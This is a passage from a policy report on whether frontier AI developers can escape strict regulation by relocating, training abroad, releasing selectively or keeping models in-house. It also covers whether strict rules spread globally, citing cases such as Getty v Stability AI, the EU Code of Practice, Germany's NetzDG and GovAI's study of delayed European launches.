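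Companies moved fastest when whatever determined their regulator was easy to move. Google and Facebook only had to change which subsidiary was responsible for users. Cryptocurrency miners had to ship machines or buy new ones, which took months, and they needed sites with electricity. None of the companies had to move most of its staff abroad to get a different regulator.

Moving to a lenient regulator also worked only if firms could keep their customers. FTX could serve much of the world from the Bahamas, and Bitcoin miners had no customers to lose. The EU's license requirement stopped most unlicensed exchanges from serving EU customers from abroad. Facebook's change worked only for users outside Europe, because the GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the company is.

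A passport can undo much of what a market-access rule achieves. Under MiCA, a company that wants European customers must obey European rules, but it can choose which national regulator checks that it does. The one-stop shop has the same effect when a company can choose its main establishment. Both systems spare companies duplicate approvals. Mutual recognition of AI safety tests would do the same, so anyone who proposes it needs to explain what happens when one of the testers is careless.

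The bank studies also found that companies want good courts, investors and infrastructure as well as light rules. Ireland and the United States offered all of these, but few havens do. There are therefore far fewer places a company might realistically move to than places with weak rules.

### Moving money and causing harm

Evidence that companies moved does not show that the world became more dangerous. Houston and colleagues measured where bank claims grew, but their data end in 2007, just before the financial crisis, so they cannot show whether loans made under light rules went bad more often. The mining figures do not measure harm. Fines show that a company broke privacy law, but not how much better off its users would have been under a stricter regulator. FTX provides the closest evidence of harm, since people in many countries lost money that a stricter regulator might have protected.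 But it is a single case, and its founder committed fraud, which can also happen under strict supervision.

Privacy regulators could act late and still have some effect. They fined Meta ten years after Schrems complained, and the fine had some force because Meta still existed and was still transferring data. Enforcement that late would be of no use after an engineered pandemic.

The cost of obeying the rules differed too. China's ban ended miners' legal business altogether, and limits on banks' activities cut into their profits every year. Today's frontier AI laws cost developers much less, so developers have less reason to leave. A cap on the speed of development would give them more reason to leave, and none of the three markets had a rule quite like that.

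The bank results are averages over thousands of pairs of countries. They suggest that most companies respond modestly to differences in regulation, which is reassuring when the total harm is the sum of many small harms. But it is hard to tell from an average whether the least careful of a few frontier developers would be the one to move.

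## Can frontier AI developers choose their regulator?

A frontier developer that wants lighter oversight could move its company, train its models in another country, release them only where the rules are light, or keep the strongest ones for its own use. No leading developer appears to have moved its headquarters to escape an AI safety law, and most train their models in the United States for reasons that have little to do with regulation. Internal use is more worrying than relocation, because developers routinely use new models in-house before releasing them, and EU law may not cover a model that never goes on sale. Even if no developer moves, users can get around a strict rule by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run.

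### Moving the company

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Abiri cites the threat as an example of companies using competition between countries to argue against regulation. Within days Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company has since opened offices in several EU countries and signed the EU's Code of Practice.

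California received a similar warning in August 2024, when OpenAI wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener that his bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later and gave other reasons, so it is hard to say how much the warning mattered. A threat to leave can succeed without anyone leaving, so the number of departures is a poor measure of the pressure on lawmakers. When SB 53 took effect in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stayed in California.

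Owners sometimes move a headquarters over a law they dislike. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, would leave California for Texas, citing a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity. The move does little to change xAI's safety duties, because neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law bases those duties on where a company has its headquarters.

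In 2026 two European governments tried to attract Anthropic, starting with Britain. The Pentagon had formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March, according to the University of Oxford (2026), after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its technology for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. British officials then sketched plans for a larger London office or a dual stock listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Neither the office nor the listing would have taken Anthropic out of American jurisdiction.

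Austria went further in June, after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched the models off for many more people than the order covered (Stanciuc, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, 2026). Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, urged the European Commission to explore establishing Anthropic in the EU. His letter offered legal certainty, market access and capital (Reuters, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, 2026). He did not explain how the move could work, and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

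Neither government offered lighter safety rules. A developer that moved to Austria would still face the AI Act, which already applies to the models it sells in Europe, and would gain some protection from sudden orders from Washington. This fits the finding from banking that lax rules attract little business without sound institutions. It also means the most serious attempts so far to lure a frontier developer abroad would not have weakened its oversight.

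### Moving the training

The best-documented case of an AI company escaping a country's law because it trained elsewhere concerns copyright. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the English High Court, alleging that the London company had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. British copyright law restricts copying done in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to show that at least some of the training happened there.

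By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained its model in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. According to Shoosmiths' *Getty drops primary copyright claim against stability AI*, most of the training reportedly ran on servers in the United States, and Getty had no witness who could describe the whole process. Getty abandoned the claim on 26 June 2025, 17 days after the trial began.

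Getty still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by supplying the finished model there. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) because the model had never contained or stored the photographs. Gringras and Righini (2025) concluded in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* that companies training abroad "face little legal threat" inside the UK.

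The ruling may be overturned on appeal. Getty won permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which a High Court judge thought could have far-reaching effects on AI models, according to Tobitt's *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal will not settle whether unlicensed training inside the UK is legal. According to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026), that needs either a case about training that demonstrably took place there or an act of Parliament.

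Copyright law differs enough between countries to give developers a reason to choose where they train.

| Place | Copying protected works to train a commercial model |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research |
| European Union | Legal if the developer has lawful access, unless the owner has opted out |
| Japan | Legal if the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself, unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
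| Singapore | Legal for computational analysis if the developer has lawful access; contracts cannot remove the exception |
| United States | Courts decide case by case whether it is fair use |

The leading American developers have not moved their training to Japan or Singapore, although these are the obvious havens on paper. Stability used American servers, but nothing suggests that it chose them to avoid British law. It still faces copyright claims, since Getty is also suing it in the United States.

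The EU has tried to stop developers from avoiding its copyright rules by training models abroad. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, extends this to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained.

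The reach of this rule is uncertain. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and a company can have a policy without having trained lawfully. The AI Office enforces the duty, and the Act gives copyright owners no right to sue over it. Owners may have more success suing over what a model produces in Europe. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model reproduces protected material, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court does not have to follow the adviser's opinion.

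Frontier laws that covered only training inside a territory would run into Getty's problem. Many of the largest American data centers are already outside California, in states such as Texas and Tennessee, where developers found land and power. California's governor's office now recommends testing during training. That testing would have to be a duty on the company or a condition for selling its models, because a rule limited to computation in California would miss most of the training it was meant to control.

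Regulators would find it easier than Getty did to learn what happened, because Getty needed a witness, while the European Commission can demand documents and fine a provider that refuses. That power still depends on the company having something to lose in the regulator's territory.

### Releasing only where the rules are light

A developer can avoid a market-access rule by staying out of the market. The law firm Weil advises American providers that want to remain outside the AI Act to write contracts that specifically exclude use in the EU. Several companies have delayed launching products in Europe, but most eventually launched them there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so China's pre-release security assessment does not apply to them. However, their main reasons for staying out are American security concerns and Chinese restrictions on foreign services.

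Withholding a product from a strict country protects people there only from harms that come with using it. If a criminal in a lenient country used a model to attack a European hospital, a contract clause against European use would make no difference. Contracts are also a poor way to keep users out, because a cloud provider may know little about who its users are, as Anthropic's difficulty in June shows.

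A developer that leaves the EU gives up revenue, which can be a strong reason to stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide, a fifth of it in the EU, and keeps a quarter of its EU revenue as profit. Leaving would cost it $2 billion a year in profit. The largest fine the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would be $1.2 billion.

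Such a company would rather risk a fine than leave. If complying with a rule cost $1.5 billion a year, it might even prefer an occasional fine. But the Commission can also take the model off the market, which would cost the same $2 billion a year as leaving, so the company should comply as long as compliance costs less. The documents, tests and reports required today cost far less. A rule that delayed its best model by six months could easily cost more, and the company might then give up Europe and release the model elsewhere.

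### Choosing obligations inside Europe

Companies that stay in Europe can choose how to show that they comply. The Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in another way that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

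| Company's choice, August 2025 | How it shows compliance | What it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others) | By following the Code | Checks against the Code; the Commission may count its commitments in its favor when setting a fine |
| Signed the safety chapter only (xAI) | By following that chapter, and by other means for the rest | The same on safety; more explaining to do on copyright and transparency |
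| Refused (Meta) | Entirely by other means | More requests for information and for access to its models |

Refusing the Code does not free a company from the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company outside the Code compare its own measures with the Code's and explain any differences. The Commission has the same powers over every provider, and The Next Web reports that these include evaluating models before release. xAI's partial signing is harmless for frontier risk, because xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic harm. Meta's refusal matters more, because without the Code's list of safety commitments, the AI Office has to judge case by case whether Meta's own measures are good enough.

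Unlike privacy law and the crypto rules, the AI Act does not let frontier model providers choose a national regulator. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself through the AI Office. A developer with its European headquarters in Dublin therefore faces the same supervisor as one in Paris, and a small country cannot attract frontier developers by examining their models less carefully.

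National authorities do supervise most high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Act tells member states to set up regulatory sandboxes for them. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before selling it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns that interpretations of the Act may differ between national sandboxes and that companies may respond with "sandbox arbitrage", applying wherever the interpretation suits them best. Governments have a motive to accommodate companies, because an early and attractive sandbox could bring AI companies to the country. Ahern cites research on financial technology that links new sandboxes with higher venture investment.

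The AI Act's sandboxes are less useful for arbitrage because, as Ahern points out, regulators cannot relax the Act's rules for participants, and a company leaving a sandbox gets no presumption that its product complies. A friendly regulator can still offer advice. There is little experience to judge by, since the Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Even widespread sandbox arbitrage would barely affect frontier risk, because the sandboxes mainly serve companies that build particular applications.

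### Keeping the strongest models in-house

Developers use their models before anyone outside can. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A company might also keep a model in-house permanently, to write code or design its successors. Withholding a model for commercial reasons has the same effect on oversight as withholding it to avoid regulation.

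The Hugging Face hack showed that a model can cause harm outside the company that developed it without ever going on sale. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the hack (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the AI Act does not cover such models.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, which normally means supplying it to others. They arguably also cover some internal models, because a provider can put an AI system "into service" under the Act by supplying it for its own use in the EU. An AI system is a model together with the software that makes it usable. Under a recital, a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once the provider puts it into service inside its own system.

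Weil reads the Act as generally not covering a model that its developer uses only internally. The same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights. Freshfields, another law firm, says the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some uses in internal processes. Both sides therefore accept that the Act covers some internal models but disagree about how many.

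Pistillo wrote the memo for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, and calls the matter an open question. The answer depends on several points that lawyers could argue either way.

| Point in dispute | For covering the model | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Is its use essential to a product or service? | The model writes the code that the company sells | Customers receive a different model and never touch this one |
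| Does the use take place in the EU? | Staff in European offices use the model, or its output ends up in Europe | The company runs and uses it only in the United States |
| Does the exemption for scientific research apply? | It covers only systems and models built and used solely for research | A model that does AI research is a research tool |
| Does the exemption for development before release apply? | Development ends when staff start using the model for ordinary work | The company is still testing and improving it |

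The exemption for purely internal processes looks weak for a frontier developer. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, so it would be odd to call its use inessential to their products. If an internal model exposed people's data in a hack, they could also argue that it had affected their rights.

A company would have a better defense if it kept a model away from its European staff and ran it only on American servers. To bring that model under the Act, the Commission would have to argue that the model's output is used in Europe, for instance because it wrote part of a product sold there. Pistillo treats this as a possible reading, but it would extend the law very far, since American companies with European customers use many kinds of internal software to make what they sell.

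The research exemption raises the greatest safety concern. A model that designs its own successors has the best claim to be a research tool, but it may also be the most dangerous kind to leave unsupervised. Under Pistillo's narrow reading, a model used for both research and ordinary company work would lose the exemption, but a developer could respond by reserving one model for research alone.

The Act imposes more duties when a developer plans to release a model in Europe. The developer must assess and mitigate risks over the model's whole life, including development before release. Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter also promised to keep developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of these risks. A company that later decides not to release the model in Europe could argue that these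 duties no longer apply.

The American state laws explicitly cover internal use, so they need no such interpretation. They leave out smaller models, though, and let the developer judge how much risk is acceptable. The EU regime is stricter on both points, but the Commission may lose its authority if the developer never sells the model in Europe.

A developer can thus choose, model by model, whether the stricter regime applies. Today, a company that withholds its best model gives up a lot of income from selling it. That loss matters less as models become more useful for AI research. If a model speeds up its developer's own work enough, keeping it from competitors could be worth more than selling it, and the company would have a commercial reason to withhold it, which would also put it outside the Commission's authority.

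### What holds developers in place

Frontier developers depend on large data centers, advanced chips and specialized staff. They could open a holding company in a small country within weeks, but they could not quickly replace a data center that draws as much power as a city. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026), a guest article by a business consultant, applies this to Austria's offer. According to the article, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's frontier computing power, and American companies supply around 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. A developer that moved to Vienna would still rent American servers or buy chips designed in the United States.

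Toma adds that a government can influence a company by controlling only one essential link. The United States requires export licenses for advanced chips to many countries, so a haven among them would need US approval to host a frontier training run. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would build a large data center in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42, which required US permission to ship the chips. Developers can expand to places without frontier laws, but the US government could attach safety conditions to the chips they need there.

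Staff do less to tie a developer to a jurisdiction. Many leading researchers live around San Francisco and London and could join a competitor if their employer asked them to move. But Google and Facebook changed which law covered their users by shifting responsibility between subsidiaries, without having to relocate engineers. An AI company could do something similar with an internal model by making a foreign subsidiary its owner. The state laws partly address this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates when deciding whether it is large.

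All these ties keep developers in the United States, so they lower frontier risk only if American rules are good. The binding American rules are state laws, which Congress could override. The ties also don't constrain Chinese developers, who have their own data centers and increasingly their own chips.

### Users who switch to open-weight models

If a strict rule makes a commercial model less useful or unavailable, people can download an open-weight model from another country. The developer of a commercial model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once someone downloads a model's parameters, the developer can no longer do any of this, and a skilled user can remove much of the safety training.

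Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model, including from Hugging Face, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, counted 13 jurisdictions that investigated DeepSeek after its January 2025 launch. The AI Act already applies to foreign providers that place models on the EU market, and it withholds its open-source exemptions from models with systemic risk. It also requires these providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but a representative cannot recall copies that people have already made.

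How much this matters for catastrophic risk depends on how far open-weight models trail the best commercial ones. In June CEPS put the lag at about six months. It cited Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3 percent on the Arena Leaderboard, a ranking based on users' votes.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a similar figure for cybersecurity, six to seven months. In CEPS's pessimistic scenario, an open-weight model equal to Anthropic's Mythos would appear within 18 months. If Epoch's estimate is right, 18 months was too long.

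A rule on commercial models can give defenders time even if open-weight models catch up within months. Suppose a regulator forces a developer to block its model from helping with cyberattacks, and an open-weight model of equal skill appears six months later. Software companies would have had those six months to find and repair the flaws that the model could exploit. CEPS sees this delay as a window for defenders, provided that access goes beyond the largest companies. Six months is enough to repair many software flaws, but governments could not build defenses against an engineered virus that quickly.

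Switching to an open-weight model lets users avoid only some AI rules. The largest open-weight models need servers with several expensive AI chips, so most people use them through a hosting company, which regulators can locate and which has customers to lose. Rules about internal deployment, theft of parameters or loss of control at the leading laboratories also still apply, because they govern what the developer does. Switching undermines rules against misuse most, because a determined criminal needs only one capable model without safeguards.

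CEPS proposes imposing legal duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. If platforms had to check models for dangerous capabilities before hosting them, they could keep the worst ones away from casual users. These checks would do less to stop organized groups, because copies also spread through mirror sites and file-sharing networks. Stopping those groups would require a check before the first upload, and for a model made in China, only the developer or the Chinese government can ensure that this happens.

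## Does the strictest rule spread, or do firms make local versions?

A developer that stays in a strict market still has to decide what to sell everywhere else. The Brussels effect, in which the strict country's safeguards spread abroad, depends on the developer selling one version everywhere instead of making a separate version for that country.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its standards without needing treaties or other governments' cooperation. An interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions for this to happen:

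- The market is large and fairly uniform, so companies cannot afford to leave it.
- The government has regulators able to write and enforce detailed rules.
- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
- Companies find it impractical or unprofitable to split their product or conduct by market.

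Bradford considers the last condition the most useful for analysis, because it explains why a company follows one rule worldwide in some fields and takes advantage of laxer rules in others. Sometimes the law prevents a company from treating each country separately, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete one country at a time. Sometimes the technology prevents it, or a second version costs too much. A company may also keep one standard to protect its reputation, since customers elsewhere may resent getting less protection than Europeans.

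The EU nearly meets the first four conditions for frontier AI. A smaller market may fail the first. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, warns that companies may leave the United Kingdom if it requires more than they already do, and recommends that the country stay close to existing international commitments and the EU's requirements.

### A forecast from 2022

Two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what the fifth condition means for AI. A company that already has an EU-compliant product can sell it everywhere or build a second, less restricted one. It will sell a single version if

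D + I > V

where D is the cost of making and maintaining the second version, I is the cost of telling customers in different countries apart, and V is what the company would lose by applying the EU rule outside Europe. (The symbols are a shorthand for their argument.)

D depends mostly on how early in development the two versions have to separate, or "fork" in Siegmann and Anderljung's term. If a rule requires different training data, the company may need two training runs. If it requires a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, the company can add a line of text for European visitors. Tesla forked late when European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, using a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected I to be low, because a good-faith check of a customer's internet address would probably satisfy regulators.

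They predicted that the EU's rules would spread for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and possibly general-purpose models. They expected less spread where markets are already regional, such as credit scoring. They thought a developer of general-purpose models could avoid the effect by forbidding customers to use its model for anything the EU considers high-risk, or by fine-tuning or filtering the finished model to meet the rules. Alex Engler, writing for Brookings, expected a more limited Brussels effect.

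Later events have not settled the question. The firmest predictions were based on the rules for high-risk products, which do not fully apply yet. A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* calls recent changes to the Act a "partial retreat". The duties for general-purpose models do apply, but they require little that the leading developers were not already doing. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought it unlikely that the United States would adopt stricter rules than the EU. US rules are still not stricter overall, although Illinois will require yearly independent audits, which the AI Act does not.

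Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live, much as global companies adopted the GDPR worldwide. But the GDPR is a weaker precedent than this comparison suggests, since Facebook promised uniform privacy controls but moved users outside Europe out of the law's reach.

### Germany's law and its imitators

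Online speech is a better test, because governments have regulated it for longer and disagree about it more. Germany passed its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017, and the penalties applied from January 2018. Social networks with more than two million registered users had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts within seven days, or risk fines of up to €50 million. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of the law in 2024.

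Other governments copied the law quickly. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019), a report for the Danish think tank Justitia, found similar laws or proposals in 13 countries and the EU. The Philippines, Malaysia and Singapore referred to the German law. Kenya and India did not, though they used some of the same tools. A follow-up with the same title (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) added Egypt and 11 more countries, for a total of at least 25. Four of the 11 (Austria, Brazil, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey) mentioned the German law. Of the 11, Freedom House rated only Austria as free online, and it rated Turkey as not free.

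Some imitators changed the law's purpose. A Malaysian minister justified a law against fake news by pointing to Germany's "anti-fake news law", although the German act did not target fake news. A Malaysian court convicted a man under the new law for claiming in a video that police took 50 minutes to reach a shooting, while the police said they took eight. Malaysia later repealed the law.

Mchangama and Fiss caution that several of these governments already had harsh speech laws and might have tightened them anyway. The German law gave them a template and an excuse. Frontier AI laws could spread in the same way if a government copied the power to inspect unreleased models without the courts and confidentiality rules that limit it.

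### What the German law changed

Facebook handled complaints under the German law in two steps. It first checked the post against its global rules and, if the post broke them, deleted it everywhere. If the post broke only German law, Facebook blocked it in Germany and left it visible elsewhere.

Nearly all of Facebook's hate speech removals seem to have come from its global rules. Mchangama and Alkiviadou report that in the first half of 2020, complaints under the German law led Facebook to remove or block 2,308 items. In the same six months, it removed about 30 million items worldwide under its own ban on hate speech, compared with 2.5 million in the first quarter of 2018. They think pressure from the German law and its imitators affected companies' global rules more than direct enforcement did. But Facebook's automated detection also improved, raising the share of removed hate speech that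 it found before any user complained from 38 to 94.5 percent. Much of the increase in removals would therefore probably have happened without the German law.

Two studies measured the effect on what people wrote. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) collected every tweet containing the word "refugee" and scored each with software that estimates how offensive readers would find it. They compared users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic, whom stricter moderation would affect most, with everyone else. After the law took effect, the toxicity of the first group's tweets fell by 19 percent relative to its earlier average. Among followers of the far-right party AfD, it fell by about 5 percent. The data include only tweets that had not been deleted, so the drop reflects both deleted posts and posts that people never wrote.

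They also found effects offline. Towns with more AfD followers on Facebook saw a larger fall in attacks on refugees, about 1 percent for each standard deviation in followers per head. A comparison with a weighted average of other countries, chosen from 21 candidates, implied about 250 fewer hate crimes a year in Germany. The effect was twice as large for attacks with several perpetrators, and attitudes toward refugees did not improve, which suggests the law made attacks harder to organize.

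In the same study, the number of people using the regulated platforms in Germany rose by about 8 percent relative to other platforms and countries. If moderation attracts users, applying the strict rule elsewhere costs a company little or even makes it money. V in the formula is then zero or negative, and the company has no reason to build a laxer version.

The rule did not spread completely, though. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared right-wing Twitter users in Germany with those in Austria, which had no such law at the time. Hate speech in tweets about migration fell in Germany relative to Austria. There would have been no difference if Twitter had applied the German standard equally in both countries and users had reacted equally. Andres and Slivko found no change in tweets on other topics, but Jiménez Durán and colleagues did.

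Critics feared that the fines would make platforms delete lawful posts as a precaution. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) examined deleted comments on large Facebook pages and YouTube channels (60 in total, according to Tech Policy Press) in Germany, France and Sweden. In Germany, 99.7 percent of the deleted comments on Facebook and 98.9 percent on YouTube were legal. The legal share was 94.6 percent on both platforms in Sweden, and 92.1 percent on Facebook and 87.5 percent on YouTube in France, according to Techdirt's *European Content Removal Laws Are Scrubbing The Internet Of Completely Legal Content*.

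These figures are weak evidence that the German law caused over-removal. Platforms delete legal comments everywhere for breaking house rules, as the Swedish figure shows. The legal share would also rise if the law deterred people from posting illegal comments, because there would be fewer to delete. An earlier CEPS study, published by the Counter Extremism Project, found that the law had not led to mass takedown requests.

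Some people in the United States now worry that European speech rules spread too far. Price argued in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee that platforms with uniform global policies may satisfy European law by removing speech that is legal in America. That can happen when a platform rewrites its global rules, as Facebook repeatedly did, but not when it blocks a post in only one country.

### Blocking by country

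Websites usually estimate a visitor's country from their internet address, which takes almost no effort and is right most of the time. Courts have accepted the method. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that the "right to be forgotten" does not require Google to remove a search result worldwide. Google must remove it from its European versions and seriously discourage Europeans from reaching it another way.

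Some companies use the same method to avoid a law altogether. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and many other American newspapers blocked European readers. In 2025, the social network Gab and the video site BitChute blocked British visitors in response to Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal material and children from harmful material. Civitai, a site where people share image-generating AI models, did the same in July, the day before a deadline for age checks. Bigger companies stayed and built a local version. Reddit, for instance, introduced age checks for British users.

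The sites that left had only a small part of their audience in Britain, and complying would have meant changing how the whole site worked, so blocking British users was cheaper. They kept offering the same service to everyone else, so the strict rule reached nobody outside Britain. It did not fully reach people in Britain either. Sign-ups for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped when the age checks began.

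A teenager who gets around an age check mostly harms themselves. But the few people most determined to misuse a frontier AI model are also the most likely to hide their location, and their victims may live anywhere. A safeguard that depends on a user's apparent country would stop almost none of these people.

### Chinese speech rules in exported models

China's Interim Measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical tests for these rules. A provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them. The provider also needs at least 500 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. Under the same standard, providers should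 not train on a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful.

The Measures exempt services that companies do not offer to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could lawfully sell an uncensored version abroad. Yet the Chinese models that foreigners can use still differ greatly from foreign models on Chinese politics. When the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions on the subject, the Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. CAISI, the US testing body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

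DeepSeek enforces the rules at two stages. Its app has a filter that can delete an answer while the user is reading it, but the filter doesn't affect people who run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek also trained the model to avoid some subjects, and it does so wherever it runs. Making a second version for foreigners would take some work, and apparently too few of them care about Chinese politics to justify it. Siegmann and Anderljung thought Chinese exports might spread Chinese standards abroad in this way, although they expected Chinese rules to have less influence than European ones.

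Bradford says Western companies do not adopt Chinese speech rules because their customers would find them unacceptable. Customers can also retrain an open-weight model to remove restrictions they object to. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored under Chinese rules, and reported that the model's reasoning was as good as before. Safeguards trained into an open-weight model can also spread by default and be removed by retraining.

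### Late launches in Europe

Besides releasing one global version or making a local one, companies can delay the product in the strict market or not release it there at all.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the United States, the EU and the UK and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

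GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 apparently counts the EU and the UK separately, since 11 and 7 percent of 375 are about 41 and 26. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data, and it held up image, audio and video features more than text. The EU and the UK have nearly the same data protection law, but the EU's rate was higher, which GovAI attributes to the EU enforcing the law more aggressively and being slow to clarify how it applies to language models.

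The longest delay for a model that led the world at the time was 71 days, for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app. Developers in the EU could use it through Anthropic's API from the first day. Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023, US and UK | July 2023 | Ireland's regulator had asked about data protection |
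| Claude 3 Opus, web app | March 2024 | May 2024 | The programming interface opened in the EU at once |
| Google AI Overviews | May 2024, US | March 2025, in some countries | Europeans kept getting ordinary lists of links |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Withheld | The license excluded people and companies based in the EU |

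The Irish Times (2024) reported that Google had also left EU countries off the first list for some Gemini features. Company statements are an uncertain guide to the reasons. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, many European policymakers believe that American companies slow their launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI had to rely partly on such statements, so its figure of 56 may be too high.

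GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, though the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026). John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, said policymakers should consider delays when designing AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

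Delaying a model's release in Europe does as little to reduce frontier risk as withdrawing the model from Europe, because attackers elsewhere have it from the start. A delay helps the rest of the world only if the developer uses the time to find a danger and then fixes it everywhere.

### Which safety measures a developer can split

The evidence from speech rules and product launches suggests that a developer can easily limit an output filter to one country, but would find it harder to limit changes made in training, the security of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or a company-wide safety framework. This distinction is useful but needs several corrections.

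Output filters best fit the idea that firms will make local versions. Some companies already give selected customers fewer restrictions. GovAI lists OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos among models released only to approved organizations. A company that can vary safeguards by customer can also vary them by country. So far developers seem to apply their filters against weapons and cyberattacks worldwide, though no law forces them to. They probably do so because a catastrophe anywhere would ruin them, which gives them less reason to filter smaller harms everywhere.

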